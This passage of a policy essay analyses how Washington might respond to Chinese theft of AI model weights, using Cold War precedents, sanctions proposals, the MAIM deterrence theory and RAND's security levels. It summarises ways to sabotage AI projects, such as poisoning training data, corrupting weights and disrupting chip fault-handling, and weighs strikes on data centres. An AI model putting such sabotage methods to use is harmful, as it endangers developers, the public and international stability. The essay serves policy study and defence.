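The 2016 discussions support fear as the explanation, while the other three rows fit habit somewhat better. Both could be true, since the habit may have formed because governments were afraid. Records of the meetings on Chinese theft would be the best evidence. If officials repeatedly proposed sabotage and rejected it because of how China might respond, fear mattered a great deal. If nobody proposed it, habit is the better explanation.

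From what is public, fear of escalation seems to explain why Washington avoided destructive attacks on a nuclear power. Habit and the small value of each theft better explain why it apparently avoided minor sabotage too. A theft of AI weights could quickly end the habit of tolerating theft if it seemed decisive, but China would still be able to retaliate with missiles and cyberattacks.

### If China stole a model's weights

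A government that thought it was losing the balance of power would accept more risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that states have an incentive to wage preventive war if they believe advanced AI can give one of them a decisive advantage. They also question whether that advantage would bring complete domination.

The theft would not reduce China's ability to retaliate, and might soon increase it if the stolen model was good at hacking. If Chinese leaders also thought the model was decisive, they would make copies, move them to protected sites, and perhaps treat an attack on them as a threat to the country's future. Both governments might then take risks that neither would have taken in a dispute over a jet engine.

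A rough calculation shows how much difference the stakes could make. Let *G* be the value of a response to the United States before counting the risk of war, *r* the chance that it leads to a major war with China, and *W* the cost of that war. The response is worthwhile only if

*G* > *rW*.

Suppose *W* is 10,000, and *G* is 1 for an ordinary theft and 100 for a decisive loss. These numbers and the chances of war in the table are invented, but the evidence supports the order of the three responses.

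| Response | What China would see | Likely reply | Chance of major war (*r*) | Value needed (*G*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | Perhaps only an unexplained fault | Secret hacking, or nothing | 0.1% | More than 10 |
| Open destructive cyberattack | Wrecked systems and an obvious culprit | Attacks on American power, water or transport | 2% | More than 200 |
| Strike on data centres | Explosions and probably deaths on Chinese soil | Attacks on American forces or territory | 20% | More than 2,000 |

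On these numbers, an ordinary theft would justify none of the three, and a decisive loss would justify only sabotage. Both conclusions would hold even if China's determination to keep the model doubled every risk. A strike would make sense only if officials judged its benefit to be more than a fifth as large as the harm of a major war.

Fear of escalation would therefore be least likely to prevent covert sabotage. China might not notice it, or might respond secretly or not at all. The main dangers are discovery and accident. In 2017, Russian malware aimed at Ukraine spread to companies around the world and caused about $10 billion of damage. A tool for corrupting one set of files could be much narrower, but the files might be on a military network. A president could reduce that danger by keeping American hackers away from anything connected to nuclear forces, even if that meant leaving some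 copies of the weights intact.

An open cyberattack would be harder to justify. Chinese leaders could not pretend it hadn't happened, and they could use Volt Typhoon's access to retaliate. It might not achieve much either, because wiping a data centre's storage wouldn't destroy its chips or backups elsewhere. An attack on its power supply could stop the chips for longer, but might also cut off homes and hospitals. If people died and the Chinese public reacted as Kreps and Schneider's respondents did, Beijing would face considerable pressure to use force. Fear of escalation would probably still prevent such an attack unless the two countries were already close to war.

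Fear of escalation would restrain Washington most from a missile strike. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines whether states could deter each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage. Delaney observes that cyberattacks have become normal, but that physical strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside current practice. AI infrastructure is also so closely tied to a country's economy and armed forces, Delaney adds, that an attack on it could seem more aggressive than the attacker intended.

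A strike would not necessarily lead to nuclear war. In May 2025 India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, attacked each other's territory for four days and then stopped. But American and Chinese forces have not fought a war against each other since Korea, more than a decade before China tested its first nuclear weapon, so neither government has practice in stopping one when both sides have nuclear weapons. A copy of the model stored elsewhere might also survive the strike. A president would probably risk nuclear war for what could be a few months' delay only if convinced that the United States was about to lose its ability to defend itself.

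## What happened when stolen or spreading technology did threaten the balance of power?

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, years earlier than the CIA had thought likely. The bomb was nearly a copy of an American one because Soviet spies had stolen the design. If high stakes were enough to bring a stronger response, Washington should have responded more forcefully to this theft than it ever did to the theft of turbine or fighter aircraft technology.

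### The stolen atomic bomb

The most useful spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. In 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists still had to build reactors and make their own plutonium, which took another four years. Historians usually estimate that the spying saved them one or two years.

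Fuchs confessed in January 1950, and a British court gave him the maximum sentence of 14 years. In the United States the courier, Harry Gold, got 30 years. Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, a New York couple whose spy ring had supplied cruder sketches, were executed in June 1953. The judge who sentenced them said they had helped cause the Korean War. Theodore Hall, another Los Alamos physicist who had passed on the design, was never tried. The FBI had identified him from decrypted Soviet telegrams, and the government didn't want to reveal in court that it could read them.

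Jailing the spies did nothing about the Soviet bomb, and some Americans wanted a preventive war, which means attacking a rival before it grows too strong. A pre-emptive attack answers an attack that seems about to begin. The idea of preventive war was older than the Soviet test. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes a 1947 report by a board that had evaluated American atomic tests in the Pacific. The board wanted the United States to be ready to strike before an enemy could do it serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, put brackets round the paragraphs proposing this so that President Harry Truman would consider them carefully.

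By the summer of 1950 senior officials were publicly calling for preventive war. In August Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said the country should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, offered to "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week", according to Time's *Background For War*. The head of the air force removed Anderson from his post. But Pace finds in *What Are We Waiting For* that many Americans supported preventive war because they thought atomic bombs would win it.

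Military planners were less sure. The historian David Holloway writes that in 1949 a committee advised the Joint Chiefs that dropping atomic bombs on seventy Soviet cities would not be enough to win a war. According to Gentile, the committee expected the bombing to destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry, but thought it might unite the Soviet people and make them fight harder. Meanwhile the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe.

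*Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study the Pentagon later released, explains this mainly by Americans' strong moral aversion to starting a war. Truman shared it, writing in his memoirs that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." It is hard to know how much the moral objection mattered by itself, because Truman never had a plan that promised a quick victory with few losses.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg has argued that the urge towards preventive war was much stronger in these years than most scholars had realised. In *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1* (Jervis, Betts and colleagues, 2012), Betts admires Trachtenberg for admitting that the documents had changed his mind, but finds him a little too sympathetic to the logic of preventive war. Even if Trachtenberg is right about what officials wanted, the United States was too weak in 1950 to act on it. Rearmament took about two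 years to change the military balance, and by then Truman was about to leave office. By the end of 1954 the Eisenhower administration had settled on a mostly defensive strategy.

The government responded mainly by building more weapons. Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950. That April *NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council policy review, warned that the Soviet Union would be able to launch a devastating surprise atomic attack within four or five years. *NSC 68* listed war as one of four possible courses but favoured a rapid build-up of American and allied strength. It also said the United States was "not prepared to threaten the use of our present atomic superiority" to force the Soviet Union into an agreement. After the Korean War began, American military spending more than tripled.

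This is a fairly clear test of whether high stakes lead a country to use force. American leaders thought the loss could endanger the country's survival, and they had far more atomic bombs than their rival, but they did not attack.

### Planning a strike on China's bomb programme

Soviet engineers helped China develop its first atomic bomb until the two countries fell out, and Chinese scientists finished the work. Although the technology was not stolen, the American debate about the bomb is the closest Washington is known to have come to using force to keep China from getting a decisive technology.

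Burr and Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000) reconstructs the U.S. debate over China's nuclear program from declassified files. One adviser recalled that President John F. Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test was likely to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". In January 1963, National Security Adviser McGeorge Bundy told the head of the CIA that Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China would be "intolerable".

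In April the Joint Chiefs sent the Pentagon's civilian leaders a long list of ways to put pressure on China:

- diplomatic and propaganda campaigns
- infiltration, sabotage or invasion by the Nationalist Chinese government on Taiwan
- a naval blockade
- a South Korean invasion of North Korea
- conventional air attacks on nuclear sites
- a tactical nuclear weapon on one Chinese target

General Curtis LeMay, then acting chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote in the covering memo that it was "unrealistic to use overt military force". China might retaliate and the conflict might grow, and even if Beijing gave in and signed a test ban, it might not comply. The Chiefs thought Soviet support would greatly improve the odds.

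Kennedy therefore tried to win over Moscow. In July 1963 Averell Harriman, who was there to negotiate a limited nuclear test ban, had instructions to find out whether Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested, and said having the bomb would make China "more restrained". American officials had considered some strange ways of cooperating with Moscow. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) describes a suggestion by William Foster, the government's arms-control director, that seems to have meant bombing the sites and calling it an accident.

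Taiwan was more eager, and in September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of its president, proposed a commando raid with American transport and technical help. Kennedy asked whether anyone could fly 300 to 500 men so far into China without losing the planes. He did not want another Bay of Pigs, the failed CIA-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. The two governments still set up a group to study raids. In December the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional air attacks, but it needed so many flights that the Chiefs suggested looking at nuclear weapons instead.

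Nobody on the civilian side had yet worked out in detail whether an attack was worthwhile. Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department, did so in a top-secret study that he completed in April 1964. He compared four methods:

- An American air attack would take too many flights to destroy the targets completely.
- Taiwan could not carry out an air attack by itself, and the United States could not convincingly hide its help.
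- Sabotage by agents inside China was impractical, because the United States had no suitable agents there.
- A team of 100 saboteurs dropped from Taiwan could do great damage but not destroy a plant completely.

Johnson thought a successful attack would be beneficial because it would give India and possibly Japan less reason to build their own bombs, but it would delay China by only about four or five years. The Chinese would probably rebuild underground with better air defences, and might attack Taiwan or American bases in the region. Covert action was the most politically feasible method if the United States could conceal its role, but Johnson preferred to reserve even that for open Chinese aggression.

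In an earlier study, Johnson had questioned whether the danger justified an attack. American forces could strike China, but China could not yet strike the United States, so he expected Chinese leaders to use a small arsenal mainly to deter attack. According to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017), he concluded that in American strategy "present policies require no change". George Rathjens, an arms-control official, later objected that losing two or three of its largest cities would hurt the United States far more than a similar loss would hurt China.

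On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson approved his advisers' view that letting China test a nuclear bomb was better than "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They left open an attack if the United States and China began fighting for other reasons, or if the Soviet Union would join in. Ten days later McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador, who took it for granted that China would have the bomb. China tested its first one on 16 October.

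Burr and Richelson are more cautious about crediting the State Department than The Diplomat's title is. A short summary of Robert Johnson's thinking certainly reached the president's desk, but they could not establish whether the president saw the April study. Burr and Richelson put most weight on President Johnson's wish to avoid a war with China, along with Soviet refusals and an election in which he was running as the peace candidate. Bundy later dismissed the episode as "talk, not serious planning or real intent", which is hard to reconcile with the Joint Chiefs' attack plan.

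The planned commando raid on Baotou could also have succeeded without stopping China from getting its bomb. American analysts believed that China's first bomb would use plutonium from a reactor at Baotou, but it used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which Washington thought was unfinished.

Kennedy seems to have thought a Chinese bomb would be decisive, but by September 1964 Johnson apparently did not. Unlike the Soviet case, this one therefore does not show how officials would respond to a loss they were sure was decisive.

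### The W88 warhead

In 1995 a Chinese informant gave the CIA a document dated 1988 that contained secret details of the W88, the most advanced American nuclear warhead. The W88 is small for its power, so one submarine missile can carry several. The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent the informant, though nobody has convincingly explained why Beijing would reveal what it knew.

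A House committee led by Christopher Cox, a California Republican, made the case famous. The Cox Report, published in May 1999, said China had stolen design information on seven American warheads and had caught up with the United States in weapons design. American intelligence agencies had published a more cautious assessment a month earlier. They concluded that spying had given China basic information about several warheads, including the W88, and had probably sped up its weapons work. They did not know whether China had obtained any blueprints, and they could not separate the effect of spying from that of published papers, scientific conferences and China's own research. They said China had not yet deployed any new nuclear weapon as a result of the spying.

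Beijing denied the theft and said its scientists had done the work themselves. Several American specialists, including the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, argued that some of the Cox Report's conclusions went well beyond its evidence. The intelligence agencies' version seems the most reliable, since they had the secret evidence and still refused to say how much the theft had helped China.

The FBI concentrated on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos, although hundreds of government offices and contractors had received similar information about the W88 warhead. In December 1999 prosecutors charged Lee with 59 counts of mishandling secrets, none of which accused him of giving anything to China. Lee spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before pleading guilty to one count. The judge apologised to him for how the government had treated him. Nobody has stood trial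 for giving China the W88 information.

Lee had copied computer programs that simulate nuclear explosions onto portable tapes, which he described as backups. Like model weights, these programs held the results of years of expensive work in an easily copied form, but a thief would still have needed to build the bomb.

Washington responded mainly by improving its own security. Congress created a new agency to run the nuclear weapons laboratories, and the Energy Department introduced lie-detector tests for some of their staff. Congress also tightened export controls on commercial satellites because of a separate concern that American companies had helped China improve its rockets. There is no public evidence that officials considered sabotage or force over the W88. In November 1999, six months after the Cox Report, the two governments signed a trade deal that cleared the way for China to join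 the World Trade Organization.

The mild response makes sense given what officials believed. China had about twenty missiles that could reach the American mainland, while the United States had thousands of warheads. The CIA also learned of the theft at least seven years after it happened, when there was little left to prevent.

### The Farewell operation

In the early 1980s, the United States sabotaged technology that the Soviet Union was stealing. The KGB had set up Directorate T in 1970 to collect Western science and technology. Its officers abroad, known as Line X, joined trade delegations, set up front companies and recruited agents. One Soviet visitor to Boeing put glue on his shoes to pick up metal samples.

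Colonel Vladimir Vetrov, who evaluated this material in Moscow, began passing documents to French intelligence, which code-named him Farewell. According to Oleson's *Farewell Dossier* (2024), a Frenchman named Prévost had once helped Vetrov hide an embarrassing incident from Soviet officials in Paris. Vetrov handed over about 4,000 documents, and in July 1981 President François Mitterrand told President Ronald Reagan about them.

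*Duping the Soviets* (1996), by Gus Weiss, is the fullest account by someone who took part. Weiss, an economist on the White House national security staff, read the files and concluded that the Soviet armed forces were basing much of their research on stolen Western work. Line X had obtained between two-thirds and three-quarters of what its superiors had asked for. The files also named more than 200 Line X officers and listed what they still wanted.

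In January 1982 Weiss proposed to the CIA director, William Casey, that the United States itself supply the wanted items on that list, altered so that they would pass inspection but fail later. Weiss thought the plan would work even if a double agent gave it away, because the KGB would then distrust everything it had stolen. Casey liked the idea, and Reagan was enthusiastic.

The CIA, the Pentagon and the FBI carried out the operation with help from American companies. According to Weiss, the Soviets put doctored computer chips in military equipment, installed faulty turbines on a gas pipeline, and used defective plans in chemical plants and a tractor factory. The Pentagon also planted misleading information about stealth aircraft and space defence. NATO governments then used Vetrov's list to expel or expose about 200 Soviet officers and their sources. France alone expelled 47 Soviet officials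 in April 1983.

Weiss called the operation a great success and said the Soviet Union never detected it. He had proposed the operation, so he was not a neutral judge, and his article gives no figures for the damage.

The best-known story about Farewell is also the least certain. The columnist William Safire wrote in the Taipei Times (2004) that the sabotage had caused a huge explosion in Siberia. Thomas Reed, a former air force secretary, gave a similar account that year, in which doctored software raised the pressure in a gas pipeline until it blew up. A retired KGB officer from the region replied that the only explosion there in 1982 was a small one caused by poor construction, and that workers had repaired the pipe within a day. Weiss, the plan's author, had mentioned faulty turbines in 1996 but no explosion, which is a strange omission. Nobody has produced a declassified document that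 confirms the story, so it is poor evidence of what sabotage can achieve. The less dramatic failures that Weiss described are more believable.

Such an operation can also stay secret for a long time. Weiss's account of Farewell appeared about fourteen years after the sabotage began. If the United States had started altering technology in 2015 for Chinese thieves to steal, outsiders might still not know about it.

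### From warheads to model weights

The strongest response and the highest stakes did not occur in the same case.

| Case | What Washington feared | Strongest response it considered | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb, 1949–50 | A surprise atomic attack within a few years | Preventive war | Prosecuted spies, built the hydrogen bomb and rearmed |
| Chinese atomic bomb, 1963–64 | Lost influence in Asia and more countries with bombs | Air strikes, even nuclear ones, and commando raids | Let the test happen and controlled exports |
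| W88 warhead, 1995–99 | Better Chinese warheads | No public record of anything beyond law and security | Prosecuted a scientist and tightened security |
| Soviet technology collection, 1981–83 | Soviet forces equipped with Western technology | Sabotage | Doctored the goods and broke up the spy network |

Sabotage seems to have depended more on opportunity than on how much was at stake. In 1982 the CIA knew what the thieves wanted and could supply it through channels the thieves trusted. In 1964 American officials feared a nuclear-armed rival but had no agents near the plants. One successful case can't prove a rule, but it suggests that a president desperate to sabotage a stolen model might still lack the access to do it.

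The target's strength probably matters as well. The United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, when Iran had no nuclear weapons and no ally willing to fight for it. It chose not to bomb China's nuclear sites in 1964, when China, like Iran, could not strike the American mainland but might have attacked Taiwan or drawn in the Soviet Union. China can do far more damage in return today, so the 1964 decision suggests Washington would be even less willing to use force.

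The United States would have much less time to decide how to respond if AI weights were stolen. The Soviet Union needed four years to turn Fuchs's description into a bomb. Eleven years after the date on the leaked document, China still had not deployed a weapon based on the W88. A thief with enough chips could start using a stolen model within weeks or months. Kennedy's first alarm about China faded partly because officials had time to examine it, and Robert Johnson's study alone took about six months. In the worked example, the stolen copy is obsolete by then, so a president might have to act on the first alarm after a theft of weights.

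A strike on data centres might gain only months, which could also weaken the case for force. In 1964 Washington decided that delaying China's bomb by four or five years was not worth the risk of war. But if the stolen model was speeding up the thief's research, each month of delay could be worth far more than it was in 1964.

Making nuclear bombs also requires large plants that are hard to replace. The attack planners had only a few sites to consider, and they still misunderstood what two of them did. Copies of a model could be anywhere in China, but the chips that run it are easier to find, so the chips are the closest equivalent to the reactors and enrichment plants of the 1960s.

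The 1982 Farewell method would be difficult to repeat after a theft of weights. The CIA altered the goods before the KGB got them, so no American had to break into a Soviet factory, and Moscow could not easily complain about faults in chips it had stolen. Once China had a genuine copy of the weights, American hackers would have to find and alter a working model inside a Chinese network, which is more hostile and easier to discover. The United States could still use the Farewell method on whatever China tried to steal next, such as training methods or an improved version of the model.

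## What stronger responses to weight theft have been proposed, and what could they achieve?

No response could reliably get stolen weights back. The files would fit on a few portable drives, and American hackers who deleted one copy could not be sure that no others existed. Suppose China kept five copies, and the hackers had an 80 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. If finding one copy did not help them find the next, they would destroy all five only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

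Washington could still punish the thief, deter the next theft, or limit what China did with the copy. These aims need different tools.

| Aim | Tools that suit it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Punish the thief | Sanctions, indictments, expulsions | The thief keeps the model |
| Deter the next theft | Penalties that the government threatens in advance and then carries out | The thief has to believe the threat and expect to be caught |
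| Limit use of the copy | Chip and cloud restrictions, sabotage, repairs to systems the model could attack | They have to work within months, before the copy goes out of date |

Repairing software is the only one of these tools that would not involve China. A stolen hacking model is dangerous because it finds flaws in software, but the owner still has the original and can use it to find many of the same flaws first. Anthropic did something similar in 2026, though no model had been stolen. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of Anthropic's document, the company delayed the general release of Mythos 5 when tests showed how good it was at hacking, and started Project Glasswing, a joint effort to secure important software. After a theft, the government could help many more organisations secure their software.

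The aims can also conflict. A public penalty may deter other thieves, but it also gives the original thief a reason to hide its copies. Sabotage works best while the thief thinks nobody has noticed the theft. A government that wanted both would probably have to sabotage first and accuse later, and in the meantime it could not openly warn other AI companies.

### A policy announced in advance

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Security Priorities* that the United States should decide how it would respond to a theft before one happens. Many of them work at RAND or at Irregular, a company that tests AI developers' security. They consulted more than 20 experts, and a national strategy for deterring the theft or sabotage of AI ranked among the ten most important priorities, but not among the ten most cost-effective, a measure that also accounts for how hard a project would be.

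In October 2024 a presidential memorandum made it official policy to protect American AI from foreign spies. But Gekker and colleagues found no clear commitment from the government about how it would respond to a state that attacked an AI company or stole its model, so a foreign government could reasonably conclude that the risk was acceptable. The US government acted against China over AI several times in the second half of 2026, but not over stolen weights.

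The proposed strategy would consist of a detailed, mostly classified document to guide American officials in choosing a response, and a short, deliberately less specific public statement to warn other governments. Researchers outside government could work out in advance which responses would be proportionate to different acts, such as stealing weights, sabotaging a data centre or coercing an AI company's staff, and which responses existing law allows. The final policy would need agreement between the White House, the intelligence agencies and at least four departments, and no office is currently responsible for securing it.

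Gekker and colleagues give economic sanctions and diplomatic measures as examples of consequences. They do not rule out harsher ones, but their proposal, though meant to fill a gap in American deterrence, starts with the tools Washington has used since 2014. Those tools have a poor record of deterring theft. The best counterexample is the 2015 threat of sanctions, which was specific and well timed. A general warning on a government website would put much less pressure on Beijing.

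Saving time is a better argument for the policy than deterrence. A study as long as Robert Johnson's in 1964 could take longer than the stolen copy would stay useful. If officials had already agreed which responses were lawful, who could order them and how much evidence each required, they could spend the first weeks after a theft finding out what had happened instead of arguing about procedure.

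Gekker and colleagues also warn against saying too much publicly. A government that publicly calls certain models strategic assets tells spies which ones to steal and hints that it can't protect them. A rigid promise could force a president either to carry out a response that no longer makes sense or to back down in public. These are good reasons for a vague public statement, but vagueness makes it easier for Washington to do nothing, as it did with its power to impose sanctions for commercial hacking.

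### Sanctions in stages

The most detailed plan for economic penalties is for distillation, not for stolen weights. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* proposes three stages of pressure on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax:

- In the first stage, the Commerce Department would put the three companies on the Entity List and normally refuse licences to supply them.
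- If that failed, the president would declare a national emergency over the theft of American AI. American cloud companies could no longer rent the three laboratories computing power for training, and the Treasury could freeze the assets of individual executives, engineers and sellers of fake accounts.
- As a last step, the Treasury would freeze the laboratories' own assets and ban Americans from dealing with them. It could do the same to foreign cloud companies that kept serving them and to chip smugglers.

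At each stage, Washington would tell the laboratories what they had to do to get the pressure lifted, such as verifiably ending the campaigns and closing the fake accounts. The purpose is to change their behaviour, and clear conditions would avoid the main weakness of the 2018 tariffs, which was that China could not have escaped them by hacking less.

The plan would work less well for stolen weights. Distillation goes on for months, and the victim can see whether the suspicious traffic has stopped, but a theft of weights may be over in a day. China could promise to delete the files, but nobody could check that it had, so Washington would not know when to lift the sanctions. Washington could instead lift them in return for a promise not to steal again, though the thief could then keep using the model it had already stolen.

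Gradual pressure also takes time. If each stage lasted three months, the harshest would begin six months after the theft. Most of the measures that limit computing power come in the second and third stages, but they would be the most urgent after a theft of weights because they reduce what the thief can do with the copy. Washington would have to start with them and leave the symbolic penalties until later. The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips has already put some of these limits in place.

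The law might be less of an obstacle to punishing weight theft than to punishing distillation. Just Security calls it a novel question whether a model's answers can be trade secrets. Weights that a company keeps on guarded servers fit the idea of a trade secret much better, and Obama's 2015 order already lets the Treasury punish companies that knowingly use secrets stolen by hacking. But if an intelligence agency kept the weights for itself, the Treasury might have no company to punish.

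Just Security expects that restricting exports of critical minerals would be China's most effective retaliation. It suggests that Washington prepare for such restrictions at every stage, limit its accusations to documented conduct, and avoid presenting the sanctions as part of a general rivalry.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) contains the best-known proposal that goes beyond law and economics. The proposal concerns what states would do if a rival seemed close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, rather than theft itself. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the AI company Scale AI.

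"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a state's project to build superintelligence would threaten other countries whether it succeeded or failed. If the state kept control of the superintelligence, it might be able to dominate everyone else. If it lost control, everyone would be in danger. Other powers would therefore sabotage the project before it finished, and a government that expected this would have less reason to start. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

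The warning sign that most worries Hendrycks and his co-authors is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human help. METR found that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research a good deal in 2026, but an intelligence recursion would require AI to do the research entirely by itself.

One proposed escalation ladder begins with spying on a rival's staff and offices. The next step is covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run or making chips fail more often. The later steps are open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, missile or bomb attacks on the same targets, and finally threats against things unrelated to AI. The ladder lists weight theft beside covert sabotage, as something a worried state might do to a rival.

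This makes MAIM an awkward justification for retaliating against China. If an American company were making the bid for dominance, Chinese spies who took its weights would be doing roughly what the theory predicts. The theory would support American sabotage only if China then used the stolen model in its own bid, for instance by having thousands of copies work on a successor. The sabotage would target that project, and it would matter little whether China had stolen or built the first model.

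Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that hackers could poison training data, corrupt the weights or interfere with the software that deals with faulty chips. Training is unpredictable enough that engineers might mistake the sabotage for bad luck. These methods are suited to disrupting a long training run on one large group of chips, so they could delay a successor to the stolen model. They would be much less effective against the stolen model itself, because it has already been trained and engineers can restore a corrupted copy from a backup and run the model in several places at once.

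Critics have attacked the theory from several directions, and Hendrycks has answered many of them with his colleague Adam Khoja.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND doubt that the threat would deter anyone. A state would lose its AI project whether it gave in or was sabotaged, so it may as well defy the threat and hope to escape sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the threat is useful even if a rival defies it. The rival would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and might avoid the riskiest methods if those were the most likely to provoke an attack.

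Rehman's objection is even stronger for stolen weights. A thief whose copy stops working loses only what it stole and the modest amount it spent on the theft, so the threat of sabotaging stolen files is a poor deterrent. Carrying out the sabotage could still reduce the damage and, as Weiss argued about the Farewell operation, make the thief distrust whatever else it had stolen.

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that neither country can see the other's progress well enough for MAIM to be safe. American spies might notice China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack needlessly. They might also miss a new algorithm and fail to act. Each side would know that the other might attack on poor evidence, which gives both a reason to attack early. Arnold adds that spying on a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from stealing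 the means to overtake it.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of this but say that the danger comes from the race itself, because two governments racing towards superintelligence would be tempted to attack each other whether or not anyone had written a theory about it. They think inspections and regular talks would make mistakes less likely. That seems a fair defence of inspections, but it doesn't much help a president who has to decide next week, without any inspections, whether a Chinese data centre is running a stolen model.

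Another dispute is over what would provoke an attack. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months or years, and that a threat need not be precise to deter. They point out that American generals have suggested they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how bad it would have to be, and that no hacker has yet brought down the American power grid. But the lack of such an attack is weak evidence that the threat worked, since China may have been saving its access to American power systems for a war.

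Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question the premise that either the United States or China could get far enough ahead to dominate the other, because the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated research could turn a lead of months into an enormous one. Nobody has yet observed this, so both sides are relying on forecasts.

### A fictional theft

*AI 2027*, a forecast that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025, describes an American president ordering sabotage in response to the theft of AI weights. In its month-by-month account of an AI race, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, the best model of the fictional American company OpenBrain, in February 2027. An AI system monitoring the company's network detects a strange transfer, and the company tells the White House.

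The president authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, the fictional Chinese company that receives the model. The attacks do little damage because DeepCent has moved many of its chips to a guarded site with no internet connection. Both countries then move military forces around Taiwan, while DeepCent's engineers work to make the stolen model run efficiently.

*AI 2027* is a forecasting exercise that draws on trends in AI, comments from experts and a series of tabletop games. Its writers chose the president's decision, so it is not evidence of what a president would do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that it predicts a race between the United States and China without endorsing one.

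The story is useful mainly for showing what has to go right before the president can act. OpenBrain notices the theft almost at once, and nobody seriously doubts who did it. By contrast, Mandiant found that the Shanghai hackers typically kept access to a victim's network for about a year. Even with those advantages, the fictional sabotage fails for a believable reason, which is that a government that has just stolen a valuable model will expect an attack and disconnect the computers that run it.

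### How well the companies protect their weights

In its 2024 report on model weights, RAND described five security levels, each named for the attackers it should stop. The sizes roughly indicate the kind of operation RAND had in mind.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person for several days, with up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks, with up to $10,000 |
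| 3 | Criminal gangs and ordinary insiders | Ten people for several months, with up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | A hundred people for a year, with up to $10 million |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations | A thousand people for several years, with up to $1 billion |

A model whose loss could shift the balance of power would be worth a top-priority operation to steal, so its owner would need level 5 security. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. In *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, Faisal (2026) attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither had fully reached level 3.

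Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments, saying RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. Outsiders can't see every defense or weakness, so that is a reasonable objection to an exact rating. But it doesn't change the answer much, because Anthropic wrote in its own August risk report that its protections were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or state hackers using chains of new "zero-day" flaws, which the software's makers don't yet know about. It added that no developer of frontier models met that standard.

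*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists ten protections for the company's model weights, including limits on how fast data can leave the network and a rule that two people must approve access to weights. Anthropic blacked out warnings about the limits of six of the ten, so outsiders can't tell how strong they are. In April 2026, contractors at outside firms used a flaw in a data-collection platform to get a key to several models, including an early version of Mythos. They could use the Mythos model for about two weeks but did not get its weights. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of finding out.

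Anthropic also expects state hackers to become harder to stop, because it keeps renting more data centres, some with weaker security than others, and because hackers are getting better AI tools. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) describes suspected Chinese hackers using an automated attack tool to break into several American agencies, including sensitive CIA and FBI networks. If such hackers can get into the FBI's networks, an AI company will struggle to keep them out by itself.

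Anthropic's other reason is that stealing weights becomes more attractive as companies check their customers more carefully and make distillation harder. Washington has been pushing AI companies to block distillation since April 2026. If the companies succeed before they can protect their weights, some of the effort that now goes into fake accounts may shift to stealing weights.

### Would better security do more than a threat?

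Good security works against China, Russia and criminals alike, and nobody has to prove who was behind an attack. It also carries much less risk of escalation. Its main drawback is lost speed. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Rosen said companies would have to cut their systems off from outside networks, check their suppliers more strictly and let fewer employees near sensitive information, which could slow their research.

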